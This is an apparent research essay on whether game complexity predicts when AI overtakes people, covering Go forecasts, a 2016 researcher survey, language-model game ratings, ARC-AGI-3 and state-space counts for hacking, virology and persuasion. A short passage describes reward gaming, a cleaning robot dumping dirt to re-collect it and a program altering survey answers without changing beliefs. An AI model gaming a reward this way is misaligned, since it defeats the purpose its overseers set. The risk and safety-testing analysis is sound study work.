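| Amateur | Go | |

Seven of the fifteen forecasts were fairly clear successes. The largest error that can be dated was for Othello, which nobody solved until 2023. The forecast for Chinese chess was close, since Hsu rates programs for the game at professional 7-dan level from 2007, two grades below the top. Lines of Action and Amazons have so few strong human players that their forecasts are hard to test.

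Both forecasts for Go were right. Go players progress through the kyu grades and then the dan grades. Allis wrote in 1994 that a program reaching any dan grade by 2000 would exceed expectations, and according to Hsu, programs did not reach amateur 1 dan until 2010.

A game's size was most useful for predicting when people would solve it by listing every position. *Solved Games (I)* (Scheuring, 2010) recounts that van den Herik and colleagues correctly expected the limit for this method to rise from 10^11 to 10^13 positions. The increase took place between 1994 and about 2007, so the limit doubled about every two years.

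Awari has 889 billion positions, according to Müller. If the limit grew steadily, it would have passed that number in about 2000, two years before the game was solved. This kind of forecast works because the method stays the same and the computation it needs depends directly on the number of positions. Neither condition holds for beating a human champion.

### Forecasts about Go

The table compares four forecasts with 2017, the year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie.

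| Forecaster | When made | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist | 1997 | A hundred years, perhaps longer | At least 80 years too late |
| David Levy, chess master | Between 1994 and 2016 | About 2035 | 18 years too late |
| Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | 2014 | About ten years | 7 years too late |
| Demis Hassabis, head of DeepMind | 2014 or 2015 | About 2016 | 1 year too early |

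Hut told *The New York Times* that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program within a few months. That was a fair description of programs in 1997, and Allis had made the same point. But it showed only how much programs had to improve, and Hut had no measure of how fast they would.

Levy had a good record of forecasting computer chess. In 1968 he bet £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. He later correctly named 1997 as the first year in which a program would win a match against a reigning world champion. Shortly before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, he explained in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* why he had not expected programs to win at Go until about 2035.

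One reason was Go's size, with 361 possible first moves compared with 20 in chess. The other was that strong Go players often cannot explain why a move is good, so programmers could not write that knowledge into a program. Levy was right about this difficulty, but had not expected a program to overcome it by learning to judge positions itself.

Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs of its time, told *Wired* that beating the best humans might take ten years, but added that he disliked making predictions. He had helped develop the method behind such programs, which judged a position largely by playing many semi-random games from it to the end. His estimate was reasonable if programs kept improving by refining that method, but it did not account for neural networks that could recognise good moves and judge positions.

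Handicap games allowed more objective forecasts, because the number of extra stones a program needs for an even contest measures how far behind it is. Hsu records that a program beat a professional with an eight-stone advantage in 2008, and that the program Zen won with four stones in March 2012. At that rate of about one stone a year, programs would have needed no handicap by 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee.

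That apparent success depends on when the forecast was made. Crazy Stone still received a four-stone handicap when it beat the professional Norimoto Yoda in March 2014. A forecaster using the average gain since 2008 would then have expected programs to need about six more years, until 2020. The opponents also differed in strength, and each result is based on one or two games. The trend was still a much better guide than board size, although forecasters could not have used it to predict the sudden improvement that neural networks brought.

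Hassabis had the advantage of seeing unpublished work. Charles Matthews, who taught him Go at Cambridge, reported on a Go forum that Hassabis expected AI to master the game by about 2016. Matthews, an amateur 3 dan, understood that DeepMind's program was then about as strong as he was. Programs from 2011 were at least as strong, so an outsider judging only by playing strength would have had little reason to share Hassabis's confidence.

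### What AI researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016, a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee. The researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, seven of which involved playing games, and at least 24 people answered each question. The dates in the table are the survey date plus the median number of years forecast.

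| Milestone | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | Mid-2019 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | Met in July 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | Mid-2022 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | Early 2023 | Not met by February 2023 |
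| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | Early 2025 | Met in March 2020, or not met by February 2023 |
| Match a novice at a random computer game after ten minutes' play | Late 2028 | Not yet due |
| Beat the best Go players with no more practice games than they have played | Early 2034 | Not yet due |

The outcomes for February 2023 come from Levermore (2023), who scored the forecasts for AI Impacts. The date for poker comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a report on the next round of the survey, and is when the Pluribus results were published. No program had entered the World Series, so counting this milestone as met depends on judging that Pluribus was good enough.

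Levermore disagrees with Zhang and colleagues about Atari. In March 2020 DeepMind announced Agent57, a program that scored above a human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a standard test set. Zhang and colleagues count this as success, more than 13 years ahead of the forecast they compare it with. A stricter reader could object that Atari made many more than 57 games.

The survey defined a milestone as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year by choosing to try. DeepMind stopped working on StarCraft in 2019, so the lack of a victory by 2022 does not prove that the forecast was wrong. The same may be true of Angry Birds, a puzzle game about knocking down towers with a catapult. The researchers expected AI to win at it first, but far fewer people worked on it than on Go or StarCraft.

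Levermore's scoring method rounds each forecast down to the nearest probability the survey asked about. Among the seven games, this gives poker a 90% chance of success by the scoring date. StarCraft, Angry Birds and the 20-minute Atari test get 50% each, and the other three get 10% each. These add up to 2.7 expected successes, but Levermore counts only one, poker. Across all 32 milestones, Levermore also found that AI had progressed more slowly than expected at games and faster than expected at writing text and code.

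The Brier score measures forecasting accuracy by averaging the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The seven game forecasts score 0.11, compared with 0.21 for all 32 milestones. But with so few game forecasts, one disputed result can determine whether the forecasters look skilled. If Agent57 counts as a success, the game score rises to 0.23.

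The forecast dates also depend on how researchers combine the answers. Grace and colleagues reported that respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to write a bestseller by 2049. Zhang and colleagues, using a different method, give 2059 for the same survey. That ten-year difference, which comes from the analysis alone, is longer than respondents expected most of the game milestones to take. In Zhang and colleagues' own 2019 survey, respondents expected an AI-written bestseller by 2034.

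### Order and date are separate forecasts

A forecaster can correctly predict the order in which AI will beat the best humans at different games but get every date wrong. This would have happened to someone who predicted in 1990 that AI would win at checkers in 2020, chess in 2040 and Go in 2100.

Levermore tested something close to this distinction on all 32 milestones. Moving every forecast later by a factor of 1.5 worsened the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.27, moving every forecast earlier by the same factor worsened it to 0.29, and shuffling the dates among the milestones worsened it to 0.31. The researchers therefore had some idea of which tasks would come first as well as of the general pace. But the test used a single random shuffle, and most of the milestones were not games.

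Complexity helped predict, at least roughly, the order in which AI caught up with humans at games. Five games in the 1990 forecasts have dates for when AI overtook or drew level with humans: checkers, Othello, backgammon, chess and Go. The forecasters put the first three in one category, chess below them and Go at the bottom, which gives seven pairs of games in different categories. Five pairs followed the predicted order. The dates for the other two pairs, chess with Othello and chess with backgammon, were too close to count clearly against the forecast. Using 2006 as the date for chess would make all seven correct.

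Ranking the five games by number of positions would have predicted the order of every pair as well as the experts did. But four of the five clear successes involve Go, and anyone who had seen a Go program in 1990 would have ranked Go last. Draughts suggests that size is unreliable for finer distinctions. It has fewer positions and a smaller game tree than chess, yet a former champion could still win a match against a leading draughts program 15 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

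Game complexity did little to help predict when AI would beat champions. Predicting a date requires estimating how fast programs are improving, which can be done from their past performance but not from the number of possible positions in a game. In January 2017, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage cited the success of his median forecast for Atari scores as a reason to extrapolate trends more often. But extrapolation also fails when methods or effort change, as they did in Go.

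AlphaGo had already beaten Lee when the researchers answered the survey's Go question, but the median respondent expected it to take nearly 18 more years for a program to beat the best players with the same amount of practice as they had. Grace and colleagues told respondents that Lee had probably played 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo a hundred million, or 2,000 times as many. The board and the rules are the same however much a program practices, so the long forecast must reflect how much practice the researchers thought a program would need, rather than the size of the game.

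## Do general-purpose models follow the same order in games?

General-purpose AI models do not follow the order in which specialised programs overtook people at games. By July 2026 one such model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had proved a mathematical conjecture open since the 1970s, yet it was weak at Connect Four, one of the smallest games in Allis's table. This is a problem for the claim about dangerous capabilities, because the systems that developers now test for hacking or virology are language models. AlphaZero, Libratus and AlphaStar were each trained on the game they played, whereas language models learn mostly from text and code and then attempt whatever task a user describes.

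### Ratings across ten games

Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning contests, launched Game Arena in 2025 so language models could play each other. According to a launch announcement quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, they played "not very well atm!" OpenAI's o3 won the first chess exhibition. Chessdom reported that the models received only text and had no tools.

The arena has since grown to ten games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rates 39 models on 147,015 matches, the latest from November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads at chess with a rating of 1648, while o3, the 2025 winner, has 931. The gap implies that o3 would score less than 2% of the points against Carbon.

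These ratings show whether a model that is good at one game is also good at others. They compare the models only with one another, so they don't indicate when AI overtakes people at any game. The table gives each model's rank among the 39, or among 28 for poker, where the ranking did not yet include the two newest models shown. In Dots and Boxes, players draw lines between dots and claim each square they complete.

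| Model | Connect Four | Checkers | Lines of Action | Chess | Dots and Boxes | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 39 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 1 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 26 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 23 | 27 | 11 | 13 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 10 | 23 | 25 | 6 | 21 | 28 |

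A game's size, measured by its number of possible positions, cannot explain the results of both Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Opus 5's results alone would fit that explanation, because it does badly at only one board game, chess, which is the largest. Flash has the opposite pattern. The ratings imply that it would score about 98% against Opus 5 at chess but only 6% at Lines of Action, which has far fewer positions (about 10^23 by the usual estimate).

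The amount of reasoning can't explain the difference either, because Flash wrote less per move than Opus 5 in both games. All eight Gemini models are in the top 12 at chess, but only two are in the top 12 at Lines of Action, so Google's training probably gave more weight to chess. The ratings cannot show what the training data contained, however.

Reasoning length seems to matter in other pairings. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating in an earlier release. Opus 5 won their series at every board game except chess, and wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as much reasoning per turn as Sol. Sol won 118 of their 200 poker matches, where it wrote about twice as much as Opus 5.

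The models also don't write more when the game is larger. Claude Fable 5.2 used about 2,200 tokens (word fragments) per move at chess, 7,700 at Connect Four and 11,800 at Lines of Action. Familiarity may be the reason. Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers with an interest in games to rate the skills each game requires, and to skip any game they did not know. All 15 rated chess, but only three rated Lines of Action. Chess is presumably also far more common in the models' training data, so they can rely on learned patterns when playing it, but may have to work out a small, obscure game from scratch.

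The strangest result is that Gemini 4 Carbon came last at Dots and Boxes, where it wrote about 46,000 tokens a turn, more than in any other game. Such an isolated failure looks more like a fault in how the model handles this game than a sign that the game is hard.

The size of some newer games is hard to define. In Werewolf, which Google added in February 2026, a few players secretly work against the rest and everyone argues about whom to vote out. Players can say anything, so there is no list of legal moves to count. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places, partly because they noticed when players' votes did not match their public claims.

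### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games launched in March 2026, removes the advantage of familiarity. Players are not told the rules or the goal, so they have to discover both by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, set the difficulty by testing the games on people and reports that humans can solve all of them.

Models at first did very badly on ARC-AGI-3, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). OpenAI traced much of the low performance to memory. The official test software threw away the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

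OpenAI wrote its own version, which kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them. In its tests, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in official leaderboard runs. With OpenAI's version, Sol completed all six levels.

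GPT-6 Astra then reached human level in September 2026. It scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. In a setup that preserved its reasoning, it scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in results from 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

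The Next Web's headline overstated the role of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test, when it attributed Astra's score to "a harness, not the model" (Constantin, 2026). Similar changes brought GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, so most of the remaining improvement probably came from the newer model, although the two tests may have used different games. The new harness also gave Astra no information about the games, but let it remember its own reasoning, as the human testers could all along.

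Better memory raised Astra's score by 37 points on the same games, so game size can't explain the gain.

ARC-AGI-3 also reverses the usual order, in which specialised systems do better than general ones. Specialised programs overtook people at chess and Go long before general models could play either game well. On ARC-AGI-3, the best entry in a competition for purpose-built systems scored 72.56%, well below Astra with its memory intact. A specialised program normally gets millions of practice games, which is impossible when the designers keep the test games secret. The competition entries also had to run offline, probably with much less computing power.

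### An open conjecture before Connect Four

GPT-5.6 Sol's results by July 2026 are the clearest evidence that general models learn things in a different order. OpenAI reports that the model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that if a network stays connected when any single link is removed, it contains a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. Sol had also completed Pokémon FireRed, a role-playing game that takes people tens of hours and has many published guides. Yet it scored 7.8% on small puzzles that people can solve.

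Connect Four allows a stricter comparison because researchers solved it in 1988, showing that the first player can always force a win. The models in each pair take turns going first, so a perfect player would score at least 50% against any opponent. The ratings imply that Sol would score about 2% against Gemini 4 Carbon, and even GPT-6 Astra only about 15%. Ratings predict the result of any one pairing only roughly, but both figures are much too low for near-perfect play.

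Finding a proof is a much larger search than playing Connect Four, by any simple count. A page of 2,000 characters drawn from 50 symbols can hold 50^2000 different texts, or about 10^3,400. Connect Four has about 10^14 positions.

The contrast is less stark than it seems, partly because Sol wrote only about a fifth as much per Connect Four move as Carbon did, and might play better if it wrote more. A mathematician can also let a model try a proof many times and keep the one that works, while a single bad move can lose a game.

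Programming contests show a similar order. In 2025, Google DeepMind's system reached gold-medal standard at the finals of the ICPC, the leading university programming contest. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the same finals, one more than the best human team. AI had matched the best student programmers about a year before Astra matched people at ARC-AGI-3. Sol remains the better evidence, because the contest systems were not the models that later took the puzzle test.

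### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail at things people find easy. It has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. In one question, the model is shown a neon sign and has to name the colour of the third letter of each word. In another, it has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them.

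The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four variants of a question, their average fell to 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). These scores understate how reliable models are on ordinary simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each group of variants around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

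Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Poor perception could therefore hold a model back in any game it has to play from the screen. It probably doesn't explain the weak chess in Game Arena's first event, where the models received the game as text.

Small error rates matter more in long games. In Game Arena, a player makes about 12 moves per game in Connect Four and 42 in chess. If a model chose a sound move 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get through 12 moves without a mistake 69% of the time (0.97^12) and through 42 moves only 28% of the time (0.97^42). Mistakes matter less than this suggests in real games, because many go unpunished.

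This is one reason games with larger trees might still be harder for general models, but the effect comes entirely from the length of the game. It would be as strong in a long task with few choices at each step as in a long game of chess.

Training on answers that a computer can check is another likely cause of the uneven record. Developers can give a model huge numbers of mathematics and programming problems and reward it for correct solutions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, expected Astra to do best in such areas (Marcus, 2026). But the result of a Connect Four game is easier to check than a proof, so models probably play it badly because developers had little reason to train them on it, while mathematics and code are useful to customers.

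### When developers choose what to train

Jones could measure how much more compute a larger Hex board requires because the training method stayed the same. Game Arena has no such control across its games. Each developer decides how much to train its models on chess, mathematics or code, and those decisions could easily outweigh the effect of a game's size.

So the claim that AI overtakes humans later in larger games should be limited to games where developers apply similar methods and effort. With that limit, it may still hold for general models. A fair test would train one general model equally on games of several sizes and compare its play with human play.

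Without such a test, a model's weakness at a small game is weak evidence about what else it can do. Anyone who had judged GPT-5.6 Sol by how it played Connect Four would have badly underestimated its ability in mathematics. Such weaknesses can also disappear quickly. The best reported ARC-AGI-3 score rose from under 10% to nearly 100% between July and September 2026, partly because of a change in the test software.

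Tools could make a game's size matter even less. A model that can write and run code could write a program that solves Connect Four instead of choosing moves by reasoning in text. It might then play perfectly, even if it would lose to a strong opponent without tools.

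## Can a dangerous real-world task be given a state-space size?

Anyone can calculate a state-space size for a dangerous task, but it depends on how they describe the task, and reasonable descriptions give very different sizes. Hacking, virology and persuasion have no rules that define a position, so whoever counts the positions has to decide what to count as one.

### Counting a message, a program and an exam

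Language models write text in tokens, and a typical model has about 100,000 to choose from. If each token is a move, a persuasive message of 300 tokens is a game with a branching factor of 100,000 and a length of 300:

100,000^300 = (10^5)^300 = 10^1500

By the same method, a 1,000-token program for breaking into a computer has 10^5000 possible forms. A 100-question virology exam with four options per question has 4^100, or about 10^60, possible answer sheets.

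These figures put virology between chess and shogi, and persuasion and hacking far beyond Go, but only because of the length and format of the answers. If the examiners asked for written answers of ten tokens each, the same 100 questions would have 10^5000 possible answer sheets, as many as the hacking program, yet candidates would need much the same knowledge.

Length has a similar effect. Another 100 multiple-choice questions would raise the count from 10^60 to 10^120, which is Shannon's figure for the game tree of chess. Yet someone who got 80% of the first hundred right would probably do about as well on the second hundred. Candidates can answer each question separately, so they consider only a few hundred options in total, but the count multiplies the options together as if every answer affected the others.

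Even for the same message, the size of the state space depends on the unit. Three hundred tokens of English come to about 1,200 characters. If each character can be one of 50 symbols, there are 50^1200, or about 10^2040, possible messages. Counting in characters instead of tokens adds more than 500 orders of magnitude.

Hacking is even harder to give a state-space size, because the computer system under attack must be described too. Suppose a company has 20 machines and the attacker either controls each one or doesn't. That gives 2^20 states, or about a million, far fewer than Connect Four has. But a full description of even one machine would include everything in its memory, and sixteen gigabytes of memory can hold about 10^39,000,000,000 different contents. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither is obviously the right one for predicting when AI will match expert hackers.

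Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make a similar calculation in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook. They imagine a program that looks up every action in a table, with one entry for each sequence of things it might have seen. For chess, the table would need at least 10^150 entries. For an hour's driving with one video camera, it would need about 10^240,000,000,000, a figure that depends on the camera's data rate. Doubling the camera's resolution in both directions would multiply that exponent by four without making driving any harder. They use these numbers to show that nobody could build such a table, and that AI needs small programs that do the same job, just as a five-line program replaced the printed tables of square roots that engineers once used.

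The number of available actions is no better a guide. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) point out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that a program can learn to choose among millions of related actions much more easily than among a couple of hundred unrelated ones, because it has to try each unrelated action separately.

### Counting only the distinctions that matter

The best defence of the measure is that it shouldn't count every string of tokens. Most strings are gibberish, and many of the rest differ only in wording. In Irpan's game of removing rocks from a pile, infinitely many positions reduce to three kinds. Perhaps a task's true size is the number of situations left after merging those that call for the same action.

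Researchers call this merging "state abstraction" and have studied it for decades as a way to make large problems manageable. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), for example, aims to shrink a task so that the best strategy for the smaller version is also the best strategy for the original.

It is hard to know which situations to merge. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) consider merging two situations if each action has the same worth in both, where an action's worth is the most reward the program could still collect after taking it. Calculating that worth requires knowing the best strategy for the rest of the task. As they acknowledge, exact merging often means solving the task first, which defeats the purpose.

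Abel and colleagues therefore study merging situations that are only nearly alike, and prove limits on how much performance this can cost. Suppose a program can earn up to one point per step, and each step counts 1% less than the one before, so that it can earn at most 100 points in total. If the values of every action in the merged situations differ by at most 0.001 points, the program loses at most

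2 × 0.001 / 0.01² = 20 points

This is still circular, because the values depend on the best strategy. Another criterion from Abel and colleagues avoids that by comparing only the immediate results of each action, which are the reward it brings and where it leads. However, its guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of original situations. In a task with 10^1500 situations, the results would have to match to within less than one part in 10^1500 for the guarantee to be useful. That is a worst case, and approximate merging worked well in the simulated tasks they tried. But nobody can work out the merged size of an unfamiliar task in advance this way. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) treats choosing what to merge and finding a good strategy as a single problem.

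Human experts might supply the distinctions, since people mastered hacking and virology long before AI did. A security specialist can name the common types of software flaw, and counting those types makes more sense than counting programs. But strong Go players could not have named much of what made Go difficult, and the distinctions that help a person may differ from those that help a program.

A different response is to replace the state count with a better measure. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) assembled 155 tasks from Atari games, other video games and simple grid puzzles, ranging from tens of states to tens of millions. They found that tasks with similar lengths and similar numbers of states and actions could differ widely in how hard they were for a learning program.

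A more informative property was whether a simple rule gives the best possible strategy. The rule is to try each possible action, continue with random moves, and then pick the action with the best average result. This worked in about two-thirds of the tasks. PPO, a standard learning program, found a best strategy in 80 of those 104 tasks (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a measure called the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps a program must look ahead before it can use random play to evaluate what follows. It predicted PPO's success better than earlier measures, including one based on the number of states. The effective horizon also changes if the program starts with a strategy learned from people instead of random play. That matters for language models, which are trained on a great deal of human writing before they attempt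 a particular task.

The effective horizon cannot yet rank dangerous tasks either. To calculate it, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a complete table of each task's states, actions and rewards. They had to shorten some of the games to keep the tables manageable, and they note that the number of states in many standard test tasks was unknown.

### What games supply and real tasks often lack

Games are unusually convenient for a learning program, for reasons other than their size. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, listed three conditions for letting AI practise a task (quoted in Willison, 2025). The program must be able to start again after each attempt and make many attempts, and an automatic process must score them.

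Stratego meets all three conditions. Sokota and colleagues wrote a simulator that updates the board millions of times a second, which let Ataraxos play 163 million practice games. If each game had instead been a week-long laboratory experiment, a thousand laboratories working in parallel would have needed about 3,000 years. Sokota and colleagues therefore recommend their method for problems where someone can build a fast, accurate simulator.

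Russell and Norvig's chapter also classifies tasks more generally, using seven questions. The table's entries for chess and poker follow their answers. The last column applies the same questions to laboratory work in virology, which resembles their example of medical diagnosis.

| Question | Chess | Poker | Virology laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the player see everything relevant? | Yes | No | No |
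| Does anyone else act with aims of their own? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Does an action fully determine what happens next? | Yes | No | No |
| Do earlier actions affect later choices? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the situation change while the player thinks? | Only the clock | No | Yes |
| Do states and moves come in separate, countable steps? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the player know the rules that govern results? | Yes | Yes | Only partly |

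The sixth question bears directly on state-space size. A temperature can take any value within a range, so a laboratory has no definite number of states until someone decides how finely to measure. Recording temperature to a tenth of a degree instead of a whole degree multiplies the number of states by ten, and so does measuring any other continuous quantity ten times more finely.

Russell and Norvig also warn that some of the answers depend on how one defines the task. Diagnosis is a single decision if it means naming a disease from a list of symptoms, but a sequence of decisions if the doctor also orders tests and monitors treatment. Virology has the same ambiguity. In a multiple-choice exam, the candidate sees each question in full, nothing changes while they think, and one answer does not affect the next. An AI could therefore match experts at the exam without being able to do the work.

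The next table shows whether the dangerous capabilities, and forecasting for comparison, have five features that board games have. The entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Task | Fixed, known rules | Fast, exact simulator | Clear score | Short attempts | Closed list of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | Mostly, until defenders respond | Often, by copying the target software | Yes, if the goal is access | Minutes to weeks | No |
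| AI research | Partly | Only for small experiments | For some goals, such as fewer errors | Minutes to months | No |
| Virology laboratory work | Fixed, but only partly known | No | Often, but with a delay | Days to weeks | No |
| Persuasion | No | No, only imitations of people | Only for what people say or visibly do | Minutes, though effects can take months | No |
| Forecasting | Only for scoring | No | Yes, once the outcome is known | Quick to answer, often slow to score | Yes, a probability |

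None of the four dangerous capabilities has a closed list of moves, so none has a definite branching factor. They differ much more in the other columns. Hacking is the closest to a game, because an attacker can copy a piece of software, attack the copy, and restart as often as necessary. Persuasion is among the furthest from a game, even though a 300-token message has far fewer possible forms than a 1,000-token program. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that a system serving users cannot directly observe their mental state, and that in areas such as online advertising and drug treatment the reward may arrive months after the action.

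A clear score also has to reward the right thing. Russell and Norvig describe a cleaning robot that earns points for each piece of dirt it collects. It could get the highest score by emptying the dirt back onto the floor and collecting it again. Checkmate doesn't have this problem, but a program rewarded for changing survey answers could learn to change people's answers without changing their beliefs.

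Even with a clear score, a long attempt makes learning harder. Dwarkesh Patel contrasts AlphaGo with language models in his introduction to an interview with the AI researcher Eric Jang. AlphaGo's search recommended a better move at every turn, so the program could learn from each one. The simplest way of training a language model rewards only the final answer, which makes it hard to tell which of more than 100,000 tokens were responsible for it.

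### Beating a champion and causing harm

Games and dangerous tasks also differ in how well AI has to perform. To overtake people at a game, a program has to win reliably. Ataraxos won 15 of its 16 decisive games against Pim Niemeijer. If the two had been equally good and the games independent, Ataraxos would have done that well in only about one of every 3,900 such series. Sokota and colleagues caution that the games were not independent, because Niemeijer could adapt from one to the next.

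An attacker may need only one success. Suppose an AI succeeds in 1% of its attempts to break into a company, and makes 300 independent attempts on different companies. The chance that all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%. A chess player who scored 1% against the world champion would be rated about 800 Elo points lower and would have almost no chance of winning a match.

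More generally, an attacker with a small success rate p needs about 3/p independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. If p is one in a thousand, that is about 3,000 attempts. An attacker could easily make that many with automated software, but even 300 laboratory attempts lasting a week each would take one person nearly six years.

The calculation fails if the attempts are not independent, and the error can be large:

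- The 1% may be an average over different targets. If one company in a hundred has a flaw that the AI can always exploit, and the rest have none, then 300 attempts on a single company succeed only 1% of the time. Trying 300 companies still gives about 95%.
- Defenders may react. If each failed attempt carries a 5% risk that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good, the chance of ever succeeding falls from 95% to about 17%.
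- The AI may repeat the same mistake every time, so that 300 attempts are worth little more than one.
- The AI may learn from its failures, which raises the chance of success above what the formula gives.

The same arithmetic limits what safety tests can rule out. An AI with a true success rate of 1% will fail every attempt in about one in twenty 300-attempt tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) contrasts tests of a few hundred or a few thousand queries with the billions that models in public use answer each day. It proposes narrowing this gap by measuring how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour and extrapolating from the riskiest queries. When the researchers used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

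The later *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also estimates the risk for each query separately, which avoids assuming that all attempts are alike. It took 309 requests in 25 wordings each, and used 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries to reliably predict how bad the worst of the others would be. Both studies measured what a model says, but not whether a dangerous answer works when someone acts on it.

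AI can also cause harm through uplift, the improvement in how well a person does with AI compared to without it. As an invented example, suppose a procedure has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A novice who gets each step right half the time completes the procedure about once in a thousand tries (0.5^10). If an AI adviser raises the success rate to 80% per step, the novice completes it about 11% of the time, roughly a hundredfold improvement. An expert who gets each step right 95% of the time would complete it about 60% of the time. An AI that leaves its user far below expert level could still greatly increase the number of people able to do something dangerous.

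The date when AI overtakes the best hackers or virologists is therefore not the date when it first enables serious harm. Harm could come much earlier where attempts take few resources and failures go unnoticed, or later if defenders use the same AI to fix flaws first.

### Turning real tasks into games

Real tasks may be becoming more like games, because AI developers now build artificial versions of them for models to practise on. According to Karpathy's review of 2025 (also quoted in Willison, 2025), training on automatically checkable rewards became a major new stage in building language models that year. Each training environment gives the model a task, a place to attempt it and a score.

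Software is the easiest source. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese language model, describes how its developers collected problems that programmers had reported in real projects, along with the changes that fixed them. They filtered out unsuitable problems and set up working copies of the software, with tests to check whether a model's solution works. This gave them more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages.

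In *SWE-Universe* (2026), a similar project, a model gets up to 200 turns to solve each problem, and a script then marks the result as a pass or a fail. Training this way raised one fairly small model's score from about 32% to 42% on a separate test of programming in several languages.

Developers have extended the approach beyond programming problems:

- The method in *SETA* (2026) turns varied source material into tasks that a model carries out by typing commands to a computer, then produces new variants with controlled difficulty.
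- Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, had language models write working copies of real websites, because real ones are unsafe to explore and hard to reset. A program with access to the inside of the copy checks whether the model completed its task.
- In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), a small language model is the entire environment. It invents the tasks, plays the user, imitates the online services and judges the result.

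These projects are a good answer to the objection that real tasks offer no chance to practise, but they don't support counting positions, because none of them needed such a count. SWE-Universe measured each task's difficulty by having the model attempt it, and removed tasks that were too easy or too difficult. This success rate is specific to one model at one time, but developers can measure it without deciding what counts as a position.

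The environments also vary in how faithful they are. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that exact simulators are too expensive to build for most real problems, and that a simulator learned from data will contain errors that a program then learns from. A program trained in a learned simulator should therefore not be expected to reach the superhuman level that exact simulators have made possible in games. Results from 2026 suggest this is too pessimistic for some computer tasks. Chae and colleagues found that models trained on their copied websites could also handle websites they had not seen.

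Hacking and much of AI research take place on computers, so developers can copy the real systems and run them. For persuasion, they can have a language model play the listener, but a program may then learn what works on that model rather than on people. In virology, there is no code to copy, so they would have to train a simulator on laboratory results, which come from the same slow experiments the simulator is meant to replace.

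## When did AI match experts at hacking and AI research?

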